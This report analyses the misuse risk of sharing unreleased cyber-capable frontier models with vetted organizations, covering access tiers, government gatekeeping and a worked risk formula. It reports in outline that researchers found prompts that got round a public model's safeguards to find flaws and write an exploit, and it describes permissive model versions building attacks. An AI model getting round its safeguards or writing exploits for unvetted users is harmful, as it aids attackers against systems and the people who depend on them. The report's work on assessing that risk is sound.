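# Marginal misuse risk of giving vetted outside organizations access to unreleased frontier AI models

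## What does marginal risk mean when access is limited to vetted organizations?

AI developers keep some models in-house and share some only with a short list of outside companies, government agencies, auditors and researchers. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the Trump administration had approved. Hours later, Anthropic announced that its strongest cybersecurity model, Mythos 5, would go to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 companies and institutions.

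When access to a model is limited to vetted organizations, someone has to decide whether to approve each one. Suppose a developer has a model that it will not release because the model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A bank wants to use it to find flaws in its payment systems, a national cyber agency wants a version that does not refuse to write attack code, and an auditor wants to look inside the model and check the developer's safety claims. All three have good uses for the model, but each organization given access is one more place where someone could misuse it.

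Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a given action and the risk in a baseline, a stated comparison case without that action. "Marginal" here means additional, so a marginal risk can be very large.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the term by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or training compute. A definition based on capability suits this question because the frontier moves, and a model that a developer withholds this year may look ordinary next year.

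An unreleased model is one that the general public cannot use, including a version of a public model with fewer safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Examples of such versions are OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, which is more permissive about security work, and "helpful-only" models, which do not refuse requests and which developers sometimes let evaluators query. An outsider can gain two things from access. The capability difference is what an unreleased model can do that available models cannot do even with their safeguards removed. The safeguard difference is what a vetted user may do with the model that an ordinary user's version would refuse or block.

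Vetted access is limited to outside organizations or people that the developer or a government has checked and approved. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) places it between two extremes. A fully closed model lowers the risk of misuse, but its defensive value is narrow and depends on one vendor's private choices. A model that anyone can use helps many more defenders but also makes attackers' experiments cheaper.

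*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "misuse" to mean the use of AI by malicious actors to enable or scale up harmful activities such as cyberattacks, weapons development or fraud. Misuse uplift is how much a model increases a malicious user's chance of success, or the harm done, compared with the best alternative. Researchers can measure something close to it in an uplift study, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a comparison between people who do a task with the model and people who have only a baseline such as internet search.

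Access depth is how far into the model a user can go. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out three levels:

- Black-box: the user sends queries and reads the outputs.
- Grey-box: the user also sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box: the user can inspect the model's internal activity in full and fine-tune the model, that is, train it further.

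The term "white-box access" is ambiguous. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let an evaluator use some white-box tools while the weights, the model's trained parameters, stay with the developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the term to mean full access to the weights. An auditor who asks for white-box access could mean either, and the two differ widely in misuse risk.

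### The dispute over open weights

The marginal-risk framing comes from an argument about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The argument began to build in 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 language models in stages, smallest first, partly because it feared mass disinformation. In August 2022 Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion, and users easily got round its filters to make pornography, some of it resembling real people. In March 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial licence. The weights quickly leaked, and two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. By the end of October the US president had ordered the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open weights.

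In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (February 2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues attributed much of the dispute over the risks of open models to people analysing different parts of the problem under different assumptions. Biology was one of their examples. Open language models can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the internet. Whether the models' ability to produce it is evidence of added risk therefore depends on what they are compared with.

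Their remedy was a framework of six steps, based on threat modelling in computer security:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the kind of misuse, how an attacker would carry it out, and who the attacker is, since a lone hacker and a state agency command very different resources.
2. Establish the existing risk. How much of this harm occurs already, without open models?
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters against phishing emails or laws against child sexual abuse material.
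4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. With the existing risk and defences in view, the analyst can tell whether a model duplicates something already available, runs into a defence that works, or adds something new. The comparison may also be with a more restricted release. Here the authors warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because users get past their safeguards too.
5. Judge how easily defenders can respond, whether with new defences or by changing old ones, and perhaps with the help of the same models.
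6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or how quickly attackers will adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies against the steps, one for each of seven kinds of misuse. Six of the seven were incomplete. Most had a clear account of the threat and much less on what should follow. A 2023 study of pandemic pathogens by Gopal and colleagues, for instance, had no analysis of how a rogue individual would fare without a language model, and no comparison with what is on the internet. Only the study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material, by Thiel and colleagues, covered every step. An incomplete study is not necessarily a wrong one, as the authors took care to point out. It just cannot show by itself that open models add risk. (It cannot show that they add none, either.)

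They also worked through two cases themselves, with opposite results.

The first was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software. The authors judged its marginal risk low. Attackers had for years had tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks. Defenders had the same tools, along with layered security and bounties for people who report bugs. The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the work with open models. It was also not obvious that closed models were safer, because asking a model to find the flaw in a piece of code is not in itself misuse. When the authors showed the same vulnerable code to ChatGPT and to the open model Llama 2, both identified the buffer overflow, a bug that lets data spill past the memory reserved for it.

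The second case was digitally altered intimate images of people who had not consented. This harm was also old. People had used Photoshop for it, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. But a user could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, then share that model with people who had no technical skill. Many of these models ran on an iPhone or a MacBook, so nobody could realistically stop their spread, and victims had already come forward. The paper found considerable marginal risk in this case and no easy defence.

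Both verdicts concern the same kind of release, but they differ because the threats, existing tools and defences differ. Marginal risk therefore has no single value for open models or for vetted access. A bank's use of a model may add almost nothing to the risk of a biological attack but noticeably increase the risk of a cyberattack.

### What has changed since 2024

The finding of low marginal risk for vulnerability detection dates from early 2024 and is too old to cite as current. Kapoor and colleagues based it on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The last assumption now looks doubtful. *CyberDualEval* (2026) is a benchmark of 430 tasks, built on known vulnerabilities, that range from analysing a flaw to producing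 a working exploit. Its premise is that frontier models can now substantially strengthen cyber defence and that the same capabilities can speed up attacks. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns.

In 2024, the assumption about defenders' tools was a forecast. Vetted access is largely an attempt to make it come true by giving defenders the strongest model while attackers have to use something weaker.

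The method is still in use, though the earlier findings are out of date. Zhang calls marginal risk a central concept in many current analyses, but warns that the shared baselines it needs are often hard to establish. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, still weighs the benefits of openness against its marginal risks.

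### From open weights to vetted access

Kapoor and colleagues divided models into open and closed, a split they called reductive but useful. Vetted access doesn't fit neatly into either category, because who may use a model and how deep their access goes are separate choices. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, from a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that the risk of malicious use rises with the level of access. To assess vetted access, we need to know which features of access increase that risk. The 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues provides a useful list of five properties that distinguish open models: broader access, greater customizability, local use, no way to rescind access, and weak monitoring. The table applies these properties to three forms of vetted access.

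| Property of open-weight models | Queries only | Work on internals through the developer's interface | Weights handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad access | Absent | Absent | Absent at first; a leak brings it back |
| Customizability | Slight, though the developer may already have removed safeguards | Present, within the tools on offer | Present in full |
| Local use | Absent | Absent | Present |
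| No recall | Absent for the model, present for its outputs | Absent for the model, present for its outputs | Present |
| Weak monitoring | Partly present: queries are visible, intentions are not | Partly present | Present |

The clearest benefit of keeping the weights in-house is that the developer can withdraw access. Zhang observes that a developer who has not released the weights can update filters, revoke access, monitor usage patterns or shut the system down. O'Brien reported that in June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline only days after unveiling them, to comply with a US directive that blocked their use by foreign nationals. No developer could do this if the weights were already on other people's machines. However, users keep what they obtained before a shutdown. They still know about any flaws the model found, and a user who has saved enough answers may be able to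 use them for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities.

Restricted access is less reassuring when it comes to customizability, which matters for misuse mainly because people who hold the weights can train the safeguards away. The cyber agency in the opening example doesn't need to, because the developer gives it a permissive version with the safeguards already removed. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that, in an extreme case, a malicious evaluator who wanted help with a cyberattack could use the helpful-only version. Keeping the weights with the developer therefore helps prevent copying but does little to limit what the model will agree to do.

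Monitoring falls in between. A developer can log every query to a model it hosts, which is impossible when a stranger runs open weights at home. But the doubt that Kapoor and colleagues raised about closed models in 2024 applies more strongly to approved security teams, whose legitimate work consists of requests that would look suspicious from anyone else. The central difficulty, according to *CyberDualEval*, is that the same request for a proof of concept (code that demonstrates a flaw) can serve a defensive test or the development of an attack. An honest tester at the bank and a dishonest one may type identical words, though the developer at least knows which organization they came from.

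If the developer hands over the weights, most of the protection from restricted access is lost. The recipient can customize the model and run it locally, while the developer can't monitor its use well or revoke access. The only remaining protection is the limit on who has the model, which lasts only as long as the recipient keeps the weights secure. Meta meant LLaMA's weights for a restricted group too, but they leaked. Meta's vetting consisted of little more than a form and a licence, and a bank under contract would presumably take more care, but a leak would be just as permanent. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting platforms can take copies down, but nobody can roll back every copy. Sharing weights is still tempting because some organizations hold data that they may not want to send to a developer's servers. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues saw finance and health care as among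 the fields where local use is most valuable.

The six steps also apply to vetted access, but the first changes most. When a developer publishes weights, anyone could be an attacker. With vetted access, the possible attackers are dishonest employees, contractors, and intruders with stolen logins. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. A rogue engineer on a bank's security team would rank well above the average member of the public on at least the first two. Vetting therefore leaves far fewer possible attackers, but those who remain may be more skilled. The existing risk has to include whatever such a person could already do with public models, as well as the danger that exists because the developer holds the model. The existing defences include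 employment contracts, access logs and the prospect of prosecution, which do little against someone who downloads a model anonymously.

### What the framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions. It has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, and it leaves out the benefits lost by not releasing. These omissions matter more for vetted access than for open weights, because preventing harm is often the whole reason for granting an outsider access. If the developer turns the bank away, the flaws in the payment system remain, but an analyst who counts only added misuse will conclude that the refusal had no downside.

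The framework also covers only known kinds of misuse. This is a serious limitation for an unreleased model, because outsiders have had little experience with it. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Part of an auditor's job is to find dangers that nobody has yet listed, so the six steps can account for the risk of giving an auditor access but not for much of the benefit.

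The paper also points to a need for coordination that it does not claim to meet. In the case of intimate images, model developers would have to act together with social media platforms. Vetted defenders face a similar problem, because a bank that finds a flaw in widely used software usually has to wait for the software's maker to fix it.

Bengio and colleagues also point out that small increases in risk, each acceptable compared with the situation just before it, can add up to a large one. They are writing about successive model releases, but the same can happen as a developer approves more organizations. If the developer compares the hundredth applicant only with a world in which ninety-nine others already have the model, it will nearly always find that one more makes little difference.

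## Which outside organizations get unreleased models, and on what terms?

By June 2026, Anthropic was sharing Mythos, its strongest model for cybersecurity, with about 200 companies, agencies and nonprofits through a dedicated programme. OpenAI also gives access to selected security teams, and both developers have programmes for life scientists. A much smaller number of testers get access to assess how dangerous the models are. Since June 2026, the US government has had a say in many of the decisions about who gets access.

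### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave outside organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Access went to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). They reach the model through Anthropic's own interface or the cloud services of three partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so their access is black-box. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source code, and to do penetration testing, which means simulating an attack to find exploitable flaws. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so price was hardly a barrier at first.

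On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. Many work in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

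A successful attack on the code of any of the new members could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion measures how much a member has to protect, not how likely its staff are to misuse the model or lose control of a login. For that risk, Anthropic relies on security requirements that each organization must meet before joining.

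Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic wanted to widen access well beyond them. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, roughly a thousand times the number in Glasswing. It also expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months.

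### From partners to applicants

Anthropic could not hand-pick hundreds of thousands of partners. Its Cyber Verification Program takes applications instead. Until the autumn the programme had a single level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic added Mythos and split the programme into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its guide for applicants, sets out:

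- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Organizations and individuals can apply, and there is no default limit on an organization's users.
- Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing and the development of exploits and other attack tools. It is for testing firms and in-house teams whose core work is offensive, with up to 75 users each.
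- Specialized Access adds authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and the networks that carry transfers between banks. The limit is 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

Like the permissions, the checks vary. A freelance bug hunter with a paid subscription can apply for Defense Access by submitting a passport and a description of the work, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to reply in two days. If a company on a Team plan gets Defense Access, every user on the plan has it, including people who do no security work.

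A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access must show one credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. It must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and uses phishing-resistant logins. The term "vetted" covers both a bug hunter whose identity was checked with a passport and a power-grid tester reviewed by US officials, so their misuse risk has to be estimated separately.

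Some rules apply in every tier. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and anything that causes physical damage. The programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so the biology safeguards still apply to security teams. Anthropic keeps users' data by default to look for misuse, but organizations that already had an exemption can use the models for internal work without data retention. Members may use the models only on their own systems unless Anthropic approves a service for clients. Clients of an approved managed service see finished work and never prompt the model.

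The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists grounds for turning applicants away, including a main business outside cyber defence, an identity that Anthropic cannot confirm, and laws that could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. The national cyber agency in the earlier example could apply as a government red team, but ties to an intelligence service might count against it.

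Glasswing's members are moving into Specialized Access and need no new approval for current models. If all 200 or so members filled their 25 seats each, about 5,000 people would have access to the most permissive tier. Defense Access has no comparable limit.

Claude Enterprise customers can also benefit indirectly from Mythos 5's findings, without joining Glasswing. In August, Anthropic put the model into Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws. The product was then in public beta for all Claude Enterprise customers, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* (2026). Anthropic also planned to build the model into partners' defence tools, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

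The advantage of membership has changed since April. Nobody outside the project could use Mythos Preview in any form, so members had a more capable model than everyone else. The current model, Mythos 5.2, has a public counterpart, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the two as the same underlying model, with safeguards on Fable that block or limit its work in risky areas. The main advantage for vetted users is now fewer restrictions in those areas, which matters a great deal to someone writing exploits and very little to someone writing ordinary software.

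Anthropic doesn't give vetted organizations access to all its models. In August it disclosed a stronger internal system, "Model 2", that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. It had no plans to release Model 2 externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

As of 7 May 2026, OpenAI's programme for security work also had three levels, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Defenders whom OpenAI had checked got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller set of partners, who secure critical infrastructure, got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version.

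OpenAI compared three versions of its model using a known flaw in React Server Components, a web technology. When a user asked for a proof of concept, the default model refused. The version for vetted defenders wrote a vulnerable demonstration server and a working exploit for it. When asked to run the exploit against a live address, that version declined and offered a defensive check. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack, broke into a test service and returned details of the machine.

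Vetted defenders still cannot get help with stealing credentials, deploying malware, hiding inside a network or attacking third parties' systems. They must also use phishing-resistant logins. OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. In May, its partners therefore gained almost nothing but looser safeguards, while Glasswing's members also got a stronger model. OpenAI named companies such as Cisco, Intel and Snyk among those it works with but gave no total. It has since moved on to newer models, including GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in Anthropic's benchmark table for Mythos 5.2.

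By then, Anthropic and OpenAI were deciding which security firms could use the best tools. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), competitive advantage in the field used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. Turning down a security firm may send business to its rivals, so developers will face commercial pressure to admit more applicants whatever the risk.

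### Life scientists

Access for biologists came later and has stayed narrower. In August 2026 Anthropic's Fable models still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, so researchers had to use the Opus models instead. According to *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic was then setting up a programme with the US government to let life scientists use Mythos-class models, and had just enrolled the first participants.

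By December the company was taking applications through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and approved researchers could use Mythos 5.2. OpenAI offers its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to qualified users through a trusted-access programme.

Keeping the biology and cyber programmes separate helps analysts estimate risk. A bank with Red Team Access can ask for exploits but gets no more help with pathogens than before, so an analyst can leave biological misuse almost entirely out of the risk estimate for that bank.

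### Testers

Testers study the models themselves, unlike defenders, who use them to fix other software. There are few testers, and they often need deeper access. The best known are two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and two independent organizations, METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release.

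Anthropic added to those commitments on 30 June 2026. It promised to give government testers early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also promises technical staff to work with the testers and a significant allocation of computing power. Anthropic made these promises on the day the government lifted a ban on two of its models, which may partly explain their generosity.

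In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a newer arrangement in which outside "embedded evaluators" work inside AI developers with access like an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic had begun working with some of these evaluators and that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps across the industry.

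One of the evaluators is Accenture, a commercial consultancy. Accenture and Anthropic both expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships*. If an evaluator's access resembles an employee's, it could extend to internal systems that no outside defender can use, such as Model 2. An embedded evaluator may therefore be able to do more harm than a Glasswing engineer, though there are far fewer evaluators and they work under the developer's supervision.

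### How the US government became a gatekeeper

Until June 2026, developers decided which outside organizations got access to unreleased models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. On paper, participation was voluntary, and the order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

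Export controls turned out to be the stronger tool. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got round Fable's safeguards and led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. After learning of this, the government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to block foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone.

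People close to the matter told The Irish Times that agencies within the same government department had tested and approved Fable only days before its release (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

Anthropic answered with a marginal-risk argument. It tried the same tasks on weaker models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, read an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). However, the comparison covers only one way around the safeguards,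 not everything a determined user might get out of Fable.

Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders on 26 June, while Fable 5 stayed under restriction. Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, but only to a short list of US organizations, and Glasswing's foreign members had to wait. The government was apparently more worried about who had the model than about what the model would refuse.

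The same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name. The company called the limit temporary and said that government approval should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight," O'Brien reported.

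The arrangement continued after June. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in mid-July that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest frontier models. A White House official replied that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since a government can let the developer set the release date and still choose the customers. OpenAI's statement about Sol is consistent with what the two people said.

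The rules are hard to assess because the government has kept them secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had finished its framework for evaluating models by 1 August but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. As of 10 September, it had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework.

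A "trusted partner" programme now runs alongside the framework and gives its members the most advanced models before the public gets them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. The criteria for joining remain unclear, so outsiders can't tell whether the government selects partners for their security, the importance of what they defend or some other reason. They therefore can't treat membership as evidence of low risk.

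### The position in December 2026

At the end of November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to gain time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

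For vetted access, the pause on releases matters more. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 each had a public counterpart. If Anthropic gives its next model to vetted organizations during the pause, they will again have a more capable model than everyone else, as Glasswing's first partners did in April.

The table shows the main arrangements as of early December, except that OpenAI's terms date from May.

| Recipients | Number | Who approves | Permitted work | Safeguards |
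|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing members | About 200 organizations | Anthropic, now with the US government | Finding and fixing flaws, penetration testing | Fewer cyber safeguards |
| Defense Access | No default limit on users | Anthropic | Defensive security work | Cyber safeguards partly relaxed |
| Red Team Access | Up to 75 users per organization | Anthropic | Authorized attacks, exploit development | Cyber safeguards relaxed further |
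| Specialized Access | Up to 25 users per organization | Anthropic with the US government | Authorized attacks on critical systems | Most permissive cyber tier |
| OpenAI's checked defenders | No total given | OpenAI | Defensive work, proofs of concept | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber partners | A smaller set | OpenAI | Authorized attacks on live systems | Most permissive version |
| Life scientists using Mythos | No total given | Anthropic, in a programme set up with the US government | Biology research and drug development | Biology safeguards relaxed |
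| Government testers | A few agencies | Developer, by agreement | Testing capabilities and safeguards | Vary by test |
| Embedded evaluators | A few organizations | Anthropic | Evaluation from inside the company | Access like an employee's |

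## How is the added risk worked out, and compared with what?

Of the 5,000 or so people who could get Anthropic's most permissive access, a few might misuse the model, and a few might have their logins used by a stranger. To estimate the added risk, an analyst has to combine these possibilities with a judgement about how much the model would help an attacker, then compare the result with what would have happened without that access.

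The formula below is a simple way to work out the added risk. It is an illustration, not any company's method, and the numbers in the worked example are invented. Real values for success rates, insiders and leaks are much harder to get.

### A formula for added risk

The estimate of added risk covers a fixed period and has two parts. The insider part covers vetted people who misuse their own access, and the leak part covers outsiders who get access through them. Each part gives an expected number of extra successes, meaning serious misuses that succeed but would have failed without the access. An expected number is an average over many repetitions, so it can be a fraction.

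> Insider part = people with access × chance that one of them attempts serious misuse in the period × share of attempts that nobody stops × rise in the chance of success
>
> Leak part = expected number of leaks × outsiders reached by each leak × chance that an outsider attempts serious misuse × rise in the chance of success

The rise in the chance of success is the attacker's chance with the unreleased model minus the same attacker's chance with the baseline tools. A leak is anything that lets an unvetted person use the model, from a stolen password to a copy of the weights. The last step turns successes into harm:

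> Net added harm = (insider part + leak part) × average harm per success − harm that the access prevents

The result can be negative, in which case the access makes the world safer.

### A worked example

Suppose 200 organizations, with 25 users each, have access for six months. If each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of attempting serious misuse, or 1 in 20,000 over the six months, the expected number of attempts among the 5,000 users is 0.25. If the developer or the employer stops half of them, 0.125 remain. If an attacker succeeds 10% of the time with released models and 30% of the time with the unreleased one, the 20-percentage-point increase adds 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.025 expected successes. At that rate, insiders would cause one extra success about every twenty years.

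To estimate the risk from leaks, suppose each organization has a 1% chance of leaking access during the six months. With 200 organizations, the expected number of leaks is 2, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If each leak reaches 50 outsiders and 1 in 1,000 of them attempts serious misuse, the expected number of attempts is 0.1. Multiplying that by the same 20-point rise gives 0.02 extra expected successes.

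The total is 0.045, and leaks account for nearly half of it. A developer that checked only whether its users were honest would miss that part. The table shows how the total changes when one input changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Insider part | Leak part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.045 |
| Half as many insiders attempt misuse | 0.0125 | 0.02 | 0.0325 |
| Half as many leaks | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
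| Released models already give a 28% chance of success | 0.0025 | 0.002 | 0.0045 |

In the last row the total falls by nine-tenths because the baseline is different. The organizations' staff, monitoring and leaks are unchanged. The rise in success multiplies both parts of the estimate, so an error in it distorts the total more than an equally large error in the number of dishonest employees.

Suppose a success costs $100 million on average. The added harm is then $4.5 million with the 10% baseline and $450,000 with the 28% baseline. If defenders use the model to prevent one $10 million attack that they would have missed with released models, access does more good than harm in both cases.

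But an analyst who points to strong public models to show that the risk is small has to use the same baseline for the harm prevented. Public models good enough to give attackers a 28% chance would probably also find many of the flaws that defenders are looking for.

### Attempts that would not have happened otherwise

The formula multiplies every attempt by the rise in success, which is right only for people who would otherwise have tried with something weaker. Others might never have considered an attack if their employer hadn't given them a tool that writes exploits. Their baseline chance of success is zero, because they wouldn't have tried, so the full 30% chance of success counts as added risk.

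Suppose half of the 0.125 insider attempts are of this kind. With the 10% baseline, the insider part rises from 0.025 to about 0.031, which hardly matters. With the 28% baseline, it rises eightfold, from 0.0025 to 0.02. So the argument that public models can do nearly the same thing is reassuring only about people who would otherwise have used them.

The calculation can also overstate the risk, because it counts a stopped attempt as zero. That is correct if the person goes back to their old tools and is no more or less dangerous than before. But if getting caught leads to arrest, the access has exposed an attacker who might otherwise have succeeded with public models. In the original example, the insider part then halves to 0.0125.

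The leak part of the calculation has no term for stopped attempts. It therefore overstates the risk from a stolen login to a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can still watch the queries and close the account, but it is about right for stolen weights.

### Shared vendors

The 87% chance of at least one leak assumes that leaks at the 200 organizations are independent of one another. In practice, the organizations share the cloud services that host the model, and probably many of the same contractors and login providers.

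Suppose 20 vendors each manage access for ten of the organizations. Each vendor has a 1% chance of a breach that exposes all ten, and there are no other leaks. The expected number of leaks is still 2, but the chance of at least one falls from 87% to 18% because leaks now happen ten at a time.

The leak part of the estimate stays at 0.02 because it depends only on the average number of leaks. However, a developer that can deal with one leak in an afternoon may not manage ten at once, and if it reacts more slowly, each leak will reach more than 50 outsiders. Vendors can also increase the number of leaks, besides making them happen together. If each organization keeps its own 1% chance of a leak and the vendors' breaches are added to that, the expected number of leaks is roughly 4.

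### Rare extreme harms

An average harm of $100 million per success could come mostly from rare, extreme cases. Suppose 99 successes in 100 cost $10 million each and the remaining one costs $10 billion. The average is about $110 million, and roughly nine-tenths of it comes from the one extreme case. A researcher who averaged the costs of 50 successful past attacks would have about a 60% chance of seeing no extreme case, and would then estimate the average at $10 million, about one-eleventh of the true figure.

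Developers write their safety rules mainly for extreme cases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with Californian and European law, covers risks of severe harm, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A $10 million theft from a bank is far below that threshold. A developer could follow such rules fully while vetted users still committed a steady number of ordinary crimes.

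The rarity of catastrophes is also an argument for the marginal-risk method. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophic outcomes are rare, depend on context and have left little evidence. Comparing two models can be meaningful even when nobody knows the absolute probabilities. The comparison helps with estimating the rise in success, which is one term of the formula. The harm per success remains a guess, and for biological attacks there are very few past cases to base it on.

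### How small grants add up

Spread over 200 organizations, 0.045 extra successes comes to 0.000225 each, or about one extra success for every 4,400 organizations. A reviewer looking at a single application wouldn't reject it over so small a risk. A 1% chance of a leak also looks tolerable for one organization, but the chance of at least one leak rises to about 10% with ten organizations and 63% with a hundred.

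If access grew to the scale that Anthropic thinks will be needed, say 200,000 organizations, the rates in the example would give 45 extra successes every six months. But the rates would change. Later applicants may be less careful with logins than the first big companies were, and public models will have improved by then. A reviewer who looks at one application at a time won't notice either change.

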